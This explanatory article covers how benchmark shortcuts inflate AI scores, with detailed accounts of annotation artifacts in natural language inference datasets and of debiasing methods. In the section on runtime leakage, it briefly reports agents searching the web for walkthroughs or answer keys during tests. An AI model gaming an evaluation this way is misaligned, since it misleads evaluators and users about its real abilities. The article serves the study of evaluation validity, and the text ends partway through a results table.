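# How developers decide whether to fix a shortcut that inflates benchmark scores

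## What a benchmark shortcut is and what can be done about one

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. It has a fixed set of questions or tasks (the test items), a rule for grading the answers, and a score, usually the percentage of items that a model gets right. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, companies quote the scores when they release a product, and buyers and governments take them as evidence of what a model can do. These uses assume that a model needs the tested skill to score well, but sometimes it can score well by relying on a shortcut instead. For example, a model that labels photographs of animals may use grass as a shortcut for identifying cows, because cows usually stand on grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. Removing a shortcut usually lowers somebody's published score, which makes the decision to remove it difficult.

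### How a benchmark works

The classic way to build a benchmark is to collect examples with known answers and split them at random into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which is withheld until training is over. The split is meant to catch models that have only memorised their training examples, since they will do badly on the test set. This separation is looser for large language models, because developers train them on a large share of the public internet and many benchmarks consist of a test set alone. Software called the harness feeds the test items to the model, sets which files and websites the model can reach, and grades the result. Scores from many models go into a ranked public table called the leaderboard.

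The model developer trains a model and reports its scores. The benchmark maintainer publishes the test set, corrects faults in it, and decides when to withdraw it. The developer can therefore change the model and the maintainer can change the test, though some organisations do both jobs.

### Shortcut learning

The weakness of a random split is that any accidental pattern in the training set also appears in the test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) built its account of the problem on this weakness and introduced the general term "shortcut learning". The term covers failures that researchers had been studying under separate names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. Another of the paper's examples is a group of rats that seemed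 to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

In a simple demonstration, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than random guessing. At least three rules would have worked on the original pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. The network had learned to use position, and no number of test pictures with the same layout could have revealed this. Revealing it takes a shifted test, which is a test set where the shortcut no longer goes with the right answer.

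An ordinary test set filters out rules that merely memorise the training data, but shortcuts can score as well on it as intended solutions. According to Geirhos and colleagues, collecting more data of the same sort rarely helps, because the new data contains the same accidental patterns. An easier way to look for shortcuts is to test a partial-input baseline, a model that gets only part of each item. If it can answer questions about a film without access to the film, the questions reveal something about the answers.

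Geirhos and colleagues were mainly concerned with shortcut rules that a model learns from data. The term now also has to cover cases where the model has not learned a bad rule, such as when it downloads the answer sheet. In this wider sense, a shortcut is any cue or method that earns benchmark credit without the ability the benchmark was designed to measure. Some shortcuts are annotation artifacts, which people leave when they write or label the examples, such as telltale words in language-inference datasets.

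A confounder is a feature that correlates with the label in the data without being a sign of what the label describes, such as the hospital an X-ray came from. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) report another medical example in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of a language model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The clean copy averaged 42.47% on those benchmarks and the contaminated copy 53.27%. The score on one mathematics contest nearly doubled, from 21.67% to 40%, while the score on another did not change. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out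 that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, and that years of picking whichever methods do best on a popular benchmark can have much the same effect.

Runtime leakage occurs when an agent (a model that works in steps, with tools such as a web browser) can get the answer while the test is running. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman reviewed old test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and found models searching the web for walkthroughs of the security puzzles in the test. They call this "solution contamination", but it requires a different remedy from contamination in training. A maintainer can often stop runtime leakage by cutting off web access, but this does nothing about answers the model learned during training.

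### The same cue can be legitimate elsewhere

Nothing in the data marks a cue as a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and Bell and Wang's 2024 review of 287 papers, *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found the same thing. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other, but hardly any of the papers used that definition. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to hold on new data, and the next, in 104, was that it is irrelevant to the task. Others objected that a correlation was harmful or that a human would not use it. A correlation can also be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful. In Bell and Wang's example, the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so somebody could predict the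 tide fairly well by measuring the light.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained an image classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at a handful of sites in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19.06% on pictures that the same cameras took on other days and 41.04% on pictures from nine new sites in the region. A biologist who plans to leave the cameras in place can rely on the first figure, and it helps if the classifier has learned the local rocks and bushes. The second figure is the relevant one if the cameras will be moved.

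Beery, Wu and colleagues (2019) later used site-specific information deliberately. In *Context R-CNN*, they built a detector that uses up to a month of other pictures from the same camera to identify what is in the current one. On a large Serengeti dataset, it scored 17.9 points higher on the standard accuracy measure than a detector that used one picture at a time. It is hard to call this a shortcut, since a detector in the field would also have those other pictures, even at a new site.

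For agents, NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, similarly asks whether a solution goes against the evaluator's intent, not whether the model broke an explicit rule or knew that it was doing so. Searching the web is ordinary work for a research assistant, but it is a shortcut in a test of unaided reasoning, and also in a test of research skill if the search turns up the test's own answer key. Many benchmarks don't clearly state what they are for, so a developer with a high score can argue that using the cue was legitimate. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, advises evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring. Defining it after the results are in is much harder, because developers then have scores to defend.

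### What a shortcut does to a score

Take a benchmark of 100 items. A cue is present in 60 of them and absent from the other 40. A model gets 95% of the items with the cue and 60% of the items without it:

- with the cue: 60 × 0.95 = 57 right
- without the cue: 40 × 0.60 = 24 right
- reported score: 57 + 24 = 81 out of 100

If the cue is absent when people use the model, its expected score is 60%. This is the clean score, which the model gets without the shortcut. The benchmark score is 21 points higher, and this difference is the inflation gap. In general, if a share *p* of the items carries the cue, and the model gets a fraction *a* right with it and *b* without it, the gap is *p* × (*a* − *b*), here 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define the same quantity for agents as the score obtained through the shortcut minus the score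 on the same task without it.

The 60% figure depends on the assumption that the 40 cue-free items are representative of the rest. If the 60 items with the cue are easier, and the model would still get 70% of them right with the cue removed, the clean score is 66% and the gap shrinks to 15 points. If they are harder and the model would get only 50% right, the clean score is 54% and the gap grows to 27 points.

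Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran a web-searching agent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They divided the questions by whether the agent's searches had returned web addresses that pointed to benchmark or exam material. The agent answered 88.03% of the questions correctly when its searches had returned such addresses and 92.78% when they had not. The agent probably searched more on harder questions, and so came across such pages more often, which would explain the lower score without the leak having made the agent worse. The study's comparison assumes that the two groups of questions were equally difficult.

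The safer method is to run the same items twice, once with the cue available and once with it blocked. The AI evaluation company Scale AI did roughly this when it caught models looking up benchmark answers. According to NIST, blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. A rerun can still mislead if the block also removes information the model was allowed to use.

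The wildlife classifier's results are very close to those in the made-up example. It was about 81% accurate at familiar sites and 59% at new ones. The background explains only part of this 22-point gap. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures down to the animal, accuracy rose at both sets of sites, but a gap of about 11 points remained. Real gaps often have several causes, so removing one cue may only narrow them.

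### Six options

The person who finds the cue may work for the developer or the maintainer, or may be an outsider such as an academic or a customer. Not all of them can take every option.

- Say nothing. Anybody can do this, and no score falls. The 81% stands until users notice that they are getting 60%.
- Disclose the cue and leave the numbers alone. This too is open to anybody. No score falls on paper, but readers will start to discount the ones they know about. A developer who discloses a problem in its own model may be the only one to suffer the discount, even if rival models use the same cue.
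- Publish a second score, with the cue blocked, next to the first. A developer can do this for its own model, a maintainer for every model on the leaderboard, and an outsider for any model that he or she can run. The 81% stays and a 60% appears beside it.
- Repair the model, for instance by retraining it so that it no longer relies on the cue. This takes the developer, or somebody else with access to the model's internals. Only the repaired model's score falls.
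- Repair the benchmark. The maintainer can rewrite the affected items, replace them, keep the new ones private, or change the harness so that the answers are out of reach. An outsider can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. The score of every model that used the cue falls, some further than others.
- Retire the benchmark. The maintainer can withdraw it, and a developer can stop reporting it. No score falls, but the old scores stop counting for much, which hurts the leaders most.

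Developers have little settled guidance on how to choose. As late as January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidelines, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

The drawbacks of a repair are very different for developers and maintainers. Suppose the developer in the example repairs its model, and the new version gets 65% of all items right, with or without the cue. Users benefit, because the accuracy they get rises from 60% to 65%. But the model's score on the unrepaired benchmark falls from 81% to 65%, while a rival that still uses the cue stays at 81%. To keep its place, the developer would have to improve the model's real ability by another 16 points. NIST similarly notes that, for agents, loopholes in effect penalise the models that stick more closely to the intent of the instructions.

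A benchmark's maintainer usually has no model of its own competing on it. To fix a shortcut, however, the maintainer must write new items, face the embarrassment of a public correction, and accept that scores from before and after the repair are no longer comparable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends version numbers, with a new major version for any significant change of design. These stop people from comparing an old 81% with a new 60%, but they do not show how older models would have done on the repaired benchmark. To find that out, the maintainer has to run every entry again, which is called re-scoring and takes money and continued access to the models. Maintainers can avoid some of the expense by planning ahead. *Measuring what Matters* advises them to hold back a reserve of unpublished items from the start, and *FictionalQA* (2025)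 describes benchmarks with constantly updated questions, or with wholly private ones that developers can reach only by submitting a model to a server.

Repairing the benchmark does not by itself make any model better, but in the example it changes the order on the leaderboard. Once the cue is gone and the maintainer has re-scored every entry, the repaired model ranks above its rival, with 65% to the rival's 60%.

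## Natural language inference: a flawed test set that stayed in use

Natural language inference tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. In 2018, researchers found that a simple classifier could answer many items in the two main datasets from only one of the two sentences in each item. Samuel Bowman, who had helped build both datasets, co-wrote one of the papers reporting this. The original test sets still stayed in use, and the published reasons for keeping them are incomplete.

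### The task and its two main datasets

Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model chooses one of three labels. The correct label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if the premise leaves the question open.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, received captions of photographs but not the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). The instructions gave the example "Two dogs are running through a field", for which a worker could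 write "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

Within two years the best models were a few points short of human accuracy on SNLI. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) attributes this partly to the captions, which describe simple visual scenes. Its dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. Half of the test set (the "matched" section) comes from the five genres in the training data and half (the "mismatched" section) from the other five. The workers again wrote three sentences for every premise.

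Both teams paid more workers to relabel the test items, and at least three of five people agreed on the label for about 98% of them. This was a good check for wrong labels, but it could not reveal a pattern across thousands of correctly labelled sentences.

### What the workers gave away

People who write three sentences about caption after caption are likely to settle into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred several of these habits from word counts. In one of their SNLI examples, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis mentions "at least three people", the neutral one adds that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction says that she is not taking money for them.

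To write a contradiction, workers often negated something, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of that label. They also described people as sleeping, since sleeping contradicts almost any activity in a photo. To write a neutral sentence, they tended to add a plausible detail, often a vague or subjective one, with words such as "tall", "sad", "popular" or "because". For entailment, they often made the premise less specific by changing a dog to an animal, a beach to "outdoors", or an exact number to "some".

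Sentence length was also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. Workers seem to have produced many entailments just by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses, every word came from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

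PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

In a later study, *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) found the word "no" 461 times in the hypotheses of a sample of 8,500 MultiNLI training examples. Of these occurrences, 407 (88%) were in contradictions, compared with about a third for an uninformative word. But even the most informative words are fairly rare, so no single word reveals the labels of much of the dataset, and a classifier has to combine many weak clues.

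Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example about the dogs in the instructions primed the workers. It contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause ("to catch a stick"), all of which later turned up as artifacts.

### Answering without the premise

Researchers test for such clues with a partial-input baseline, which in this field is a model trained and tested on hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the model has nothing to infer from, so it should do no better than always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against 34.3% for the most common label. On MultiNLI, it labelled 53.9% of the matched section and 52.3% of the mismatched section correctly, against 35.4% and 35.2%.

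Some of the classifier's correct answers are lucky guesses, so its 67% accuracy overstates the share of items that contain a giveaway. If a share *c* of the items has a clue that settles the label, and the classifier guesses 34.3% of the rest correctly, then *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.343 = 0.67, and *c* is about one half. The same calculation gives a little under 30% for the matched section of MultiNLI. Both figures are rough, because real clues vary in how strongly they indicate the label, but they are still large.

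Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the test on ten datasets. Their model beat always guessing the most common label on six of them. The largest relative gains were on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%) and MultiNLI (about 55% against 35%), the only two of the ten whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the dataset. On the other four, whose hypotheses all came from existing sentences or automatic edits, the model did no better than guessing the most common label.

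Writing hypotheses to order was only one cause. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, the hypothesis-only model got 86.6% right, more than the best published result for a full model (80.6%). Many of the dataset's hypotheses were sentences like "Experts were sentient", which a model can judge from general knowledge. Poliak and colleagues considered this a different kind of bias, since knowing that experts are sentient is arguably part of understanding language. In another dataset, the false hypotheses tended to be ungrammatical, so a model could use grammar as a clue.

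A partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the leading models use it. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier answered correctly, and a hard part, which it got wrong. They retrained three of the strongest models of the time and scored them on both parts. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the MultiNLI figures are for its matched section.

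| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

All three models scored much lower on the hard items but stayed well above chance, so they must have been using the premise to some extent. DIIN's clean score on SNLI is probably between the 72.7% it scored on the hard items and 86.5%, which would make the inflation gap smaller than 14 points. The hard items understate the clean score because they are only those where the clues led the simple classifier to a wrong answer, which penalises any model that gives the clues weight.

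The three models rank in the same order on the hard items as on the full test, but the gaps between them differ. DIIN's lead over DAM grows from 1.8 points on all of SNLI to 3.3 on the hard part, and from 5.0 to 8.3 on MultiNLI.

### What the maintainers did

Gururangan and colleagues published the hard subsets and encouraged others to use them "in addition to the original benchmarks". Poliak and colleagues wrote that giveaway words do not invalidate a dataset, and asked researchers to compare new models with hypothesis-only versions of the same models.

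The 2018 papers explain why nobody simply deleted the easy items. According to Gururangan and colleagues, deletion can create a new artifact. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a clue to those labels. Deletion also removes real inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". Because the problem is the mix of examples and no individual example is wrong, they suggested balancing the clues across the labels instead. These are good reasons not to filter the data, but neither paper gives a reason to keep the original test as the main score.

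MultiNLI then reached a much larger audience through GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks with one leaderboard and an average score. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which Bowman also co-authored, used the standard MultiNLI test set, with private labels from MultiNLI's authors, and recommended SNLI as extra training data. The team chose existing datasets because the field had "implicitly agreed" that these were challenging and interesting. Their description of MultiNLI does not mention the artifacts.

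Wang, Singh and colleagues knew about the problem, since their GLUE paper cites the new findings and checks GLUE's small hand-written diagnostic set for the same fault. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and MultiNLI got 32.7% and 36.4% on that set, which is close to chance. They also repaired another GLUE task, QNLI, and released a new version after finding that models could solve an easier problem than the intended one. They may have repaired QNLI but not MultiNLI because QNLI took less effort to fix. QNLI was converted automatically from an existing question-answering dataset, so they could change the conversion and run it again, whereas MultiNLI would have needed people to write new sentences.

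*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) says GLUE became a "general marker of progress" for the field. Its successor, SuperGLUE, arrived in 2019 and did not include MultiNLI among its eight tasks. But Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) wrote in *SuperGLUE* that they were replacing GLUE because models had passed the level of non-expert humans, which left little room for improvement. Evidence that shortcuts had inflated the scores had led only to extra tests. Researchers still use the old datasets. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, evaluates large language models on the development sets of both SNLI and MultiNLI.

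### Attempts at a replacement

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried to make a test that would resist shortcuts by having people write examples to fool a model. A worker received a passage and a label, and wrote hypotheses until the model got one wrong or the worker ran out of attempts. Other workers then checked whether the intended label was right. Verified failures went into the test set. The team then trained a stronger model on the new data and started another round. The three rounds produced 3,200 test items.

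The old clues were nearly useless on these items. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33%, where chance is 33%. With the new training data included, the hypothesis-only model scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds, so there were some new clues to learn. The full model, which also saw the premise, scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. Seeing the premise therefore added less than three points in each of the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues took this small gain as a sign of how difficult the test was.

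They did not propose to drop the older tests, and cited record scores on SNLI and MultiNLI as one benefit of the new training data. Their results also suggest that the old shortcut mattered less as models improved. The best model scored 84.7% on the hard part of SNLI and 92.6% on the full test, a gap of about 8 points, compared with about 14 for DIIN. Other researchers built tests for particular shortcuts, such as HANS, which targets word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

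Bowman's group meanwhile looked for a better way to collect the data. In the 2020 study with the count of "no", they compared the MultiNLI method with four variations, collecting 8,500 training examples with each. In one, annotators read whole paragraphs instead of single sentences. In two others, they edited a sentence already in the text box, either the premise or a similar sentence. In the last, they wrote something that was true (or false) of one premise but not of a similar one.

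The variations reduced the artifacts. Hypothesis-only accuracy was 57.9% with the original method, 48.3% with paragraphs and 40.4% when annotators edited the premise. But the main purpose was to find good training data for models that would go on to other tasks, and all four variations were worse for this than the original method. The language model RoBERTa averaged 67.3 on SuperGLUE without any inference training, 72.2 after training on data from the original method, and between 69.2 and 70.3 after training on the variations. The study concluded that artifacts were "a tolerable side-effect" of the creativity that open-ended writing encourages.

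This is a reason to keep the method for training data, but it has little bearing on the test sets. Bowman and colleagues built no test sets with the new methods, but noted that they might well be useful for evaluation.

Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, then tried collecting examples without asking workers to write any. They paired similar sentences automatically, either from news and Wikipedia text or by translating foreign sentences that matched English ones, and paid workers only to label the pairs. For the same money (about $1,800 for each news dataset and $1,450 for each Wikipedia one), this produced twice as many examples, but models trained on them generally did worse. The pairing also strengthened a different shortcut, which was to guess the label from word overlap. In the automatically paired news data, premise and hypothesis shared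 47% of their words on average in entailments and 22% in contradictions, compared with 24% and 18% in the data people wrote.

Of these papers, their conclusion comes closest to stating a reason for keeping the old approach. They wrote that MultiNLI-style data, despite its known issues, is "still the most effective" for both evaluation and transfer to other tasks. The experiments support the claim about transfer better than the claim about evaluation, because they mostly measure how well models do after training on each kind of data. This does not show whether a test made in the same way ranks models correctly.

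### Is a flawed test better than none?

None of the maintainers published a full defence of the original test sets, but these papers contain arguments for keeping them. Most obviously, keeping them lets researchers compare old and new results. In the 2018 experiment, the flaw also did not change the ranking of the three models. Collecting new data is expensive, and the obvious alternatives had failed or introduced artifacts of their own. A maintainer could also reasonably say that everyone knew about the flaw and could report results on the hard subset too.

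Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, rejected that position. They called evaluation in the field "broken" and set out four requirements for a good benchmark: it should test the task validly, have reliable labels, be big enough to detect small improvements, and discourage socially biased models. To be valid, they argued, a benchmark must be free enough of artifacts that a model can get near human scores only by showing the intended skills. A test does not meet this standard if models match people on it and then fail simple examples, even if everybody uses it.

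They were just as skeptical of the adversarial approach. If a test contains only items that one model got wrong, another model can score well by making different mistakes rather than fewer. Such a test may also leave out skills that the first model already had. The Adversarial NLI results are consistent with this concern. RoBERTa was the model used to select items in rounds two and three, and on those rounds it scored below XLNet, which had the same training data, although it beat XLNet on both SNLI and MultiNLI.

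Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour. They wanted a dataset that large because tiny differences between excellent models are hard to detect, and they thought the field should weigh the cost against the research time and computing it wastes when it cannot measure progress. For 20,000 examples, the size of MultiNLI's test set, the same assumptions give between $40,000 and $50,000, so cost alone is a weak explanation for leaving that test set unchanged. The harder problem was that nobody had shown how to get thousands of varied hypotheses from ordinary writers without leaving clues to the correct labels. Bowman and Dahl's suggestions included paying bonuses for avoiding overused words and having experts fill gaps in a crowdsourced set, but they admitted that good evidence of validity would be difficult to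 get.

Their paper also gives a reason to doubt that a voluntary second score is enough. SuperGLUE required anyone who wanted test results to also run a gender bias test, but most papers that reported those results left out the bias score. A hard-subset score is just as easy to omit, and it is nearly always lower than the main score.

### Multiple-choice tests in 2026

A test similar to hypothesis-only testing gives a model the answer options of a multiple-choice question without the question itself. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used this test in an audit of twelve benchmarks, with up to 1,000 questions from each. It did not count every success as a shortcut, because a model can sometimes infer the question from the options. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the can because it is the only drink. It might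 also infer that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

To separate these cases, they had three strong language models answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. They counted an item as having a shortcut if the models chose the right answer but the guessed question did not match the real one. GPT-5, one of the three, also judged whether the questions matched and agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. By this measure, 31% of items in HellaSwag (a test of choosing the right continuation), 23% in SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and 12% in MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) had shortcuts. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the items without the question, but only 6% remained after the audit excluded those where the models had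 reconstructed the question. A high partial-input score can therefore greatly overstate the problem, as it did for the hypotheses about sentient experts.

Balepur and colleagues then removed the flagged items and ranked ten models again, and the order did not change. The models were also no more accurate on the flagged items, averaging 73% on them and 77% on the rest across the twelve benchmarks. This does not prove that the shortcuts were harmless, because the two groups may differ in difficulty for other reasons. But the unchanged order gives a maintainer who cares only about rankings little reason to act.

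The audit also covered benchmarks that other researchers had already repaired. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up HellaSwag, had slightly more items with shortcuts than the original (34%). MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by a language model. Average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, but part of the drop seems to have come from bad questions. The share of items with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the official answer is "zero" and one of the new "wrong" options is "does not change".

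## Retraining language models to ignore the cue: what it costs in accuracy

The maintainers of MultiNLI left its test set unchanged, but developers could still try to remove a shortcut from their models. From 2019 on, several research groups found ways to retrain models to rely less on a known cue. The retrained models typically scored five to eight points higher on a test designed so that relying on the cue fails, but most scored about a point lower on MultiNLI itself, which is the only change visible on a leaderboard that ranks models by MultiNLI accuracy.

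### The word-overlap rule

Besides telltale words in the hypothesis, MultiNLI had a shortcut that involves both sentences, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. A model using this shortcut answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The rule works for "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge", but fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

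Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage a model from using this rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit it and 261 that break it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle those by learning a second rule about negation.

They then built a shifted test called HANS by filling in templates to make 30,000 sentence pairs. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from it. The pairs come in three equal groups:

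- Word overlap: the hypothesis reorders or skips words, as in the example about the doctor.
- Unbroken run: the hypothesis copies consecutive words ("The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced").
- Complete clause: the copied words also form a full clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept").

One of the models they tested was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which was then among the best at this task. After training on MultiNLI, it scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, it answered "entailment" almost every time:

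| HANS group | Accuracy when entailment is right | Accuracy when entailment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | 98% | 16% |

Accuracy averages about 55%, and a model that always answered "entailment" would get 50%. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right and did equally well on both halves, and three linguists got 97%, so difficult sentences do not explain the pattern.

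The problem may still be smaller than the HANS results suggest. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, selected examples from MultiNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise. BERT got 82.5% of the non-entailment examples in this set right, compared with 12.9% of those in HANS. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the drop. A developer therefore cannot use HANS to work out how much of BERT's 84% accuracy came from the shortcut.

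The quickest way to raise a HANS score is to train on sentences like those in HANS. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentence pairs from the same templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then got nearly all of HANS right, and its MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. But the gains depended partly on how closely the training sentences matched the test. When they left out one kind of passive sentence, BERT got 0% on that kind, probably because the remaining passives all had the opposite label. On another group's test of word order in comparisons, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

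### Three repairs

Other researchers looked for a repair that needed no examples of the shifted test. The three below all start by training a small "bias-only" model that has access to the cue and nothing else. For word overlap, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, gave it facts such as the percentage of hypothesis words that appear in the premise. For telltale words, it gets the hypothesis alone, like the partial-input baselines of 2018. The developer has to know the cue in advance. (Worst-group training, which concentrates on whichever group of examples a model handles worst, usually requires similar knowledge.)

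**Product of experts.** This method trains the main model as half of a pair. For each training example, the developer multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

combined(label) = p(label) × b(label) / Σ [ p(k) × b(k) ]

Here *p* is the main model's probability, *b* is the bias-only model's, and the sum runs over all labels *k*. Suppose the words of a sentence pair overlap completely. The bias-only model gives entailment 0.80 and the other two labels 0.10 each, while the half-trained main model gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

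- entailment: 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.400
- neutral: 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025
- contradiction: 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025

Dividing by the total, 0.45, gives 0.89, 0.06 and 0.06. Training corrects the main model according to the pair's error instead of the main model's own. If entailment is the right answer, the pair is only 0.11 short of certainty, compared with 0.50 for the main model alone, so the example changes the main model little. If neutral is the right answer, the pair is 0.94 short, compared with 0.75 for the main model alone, so the correction is larger than usual. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model.

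*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed much the same idea at the same time. The multiplication is correct only if the cue and the rest of the example are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues tested a case where they are not, by planting an artificial cue in MultiNLI along with a sign of when the cue was reliable. When the sign marked the cue as unreliable, the repaired model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the cue indicated. A model that ignored the cue would have assigned that label 33%, so the repair had overcorrected.

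In **example reweighting**, the developer trains the main model alone but makes some examples count for less. In the simplest version, which Clark and colleagues used as a baseline, each example's weight is 1 minus the probability the bias-only model gives to the right label. In the case above, the weight is 0.20 if the right label is entailment and 0.90 if it is neutral. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, squared these weights, which gives 0.04 and 0.81. Reweighting does almost nothing if the bias-only model is about equally confident on every example, since all the weights are then nearly the same.

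Both methods waste training data. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues showed that, with the product of experts, an example has no effect on the main model if the bias-only model is certain of the right answer. Such examples may still contain useful information about language.

**Confidence regularisation.** Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, designed this method to avoid the loss on the standard test. It keeps every example but teaches the model to be less sure of those that the cue gives away:

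1. Train the bias-only model, and record the probability *β* that it gives to the right label of each training example.
2. Train an ordinary model, called the teacher, on the same data, and record its probabilities.
3. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − *β*, and rescale them to add up to 1.
4. Train a fresh copy of the model to reproduce these new probabilities instead of the original labels.

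Suppose the teacher gives the right label a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. If *β* is 0.8, the new targets are about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. If *β* is 0.1, they are 0.87, 0.06 and 0.06, almost unchanged. The right label still has the highest probability in both cases, so the model can still learn from the example.

### What the repairs gained and lost

The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent before and after each repair for word overlap. The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs with different random seeds, which determine random details such as the order of the examples. Clark and colleagues gave no standard deviations for HANS, but noticed that results varied a lot between runs.

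| Repair | Tested by | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | 84.24 to 82.97 (−1.27) | 62.40 to 67.92 (+5.52) |
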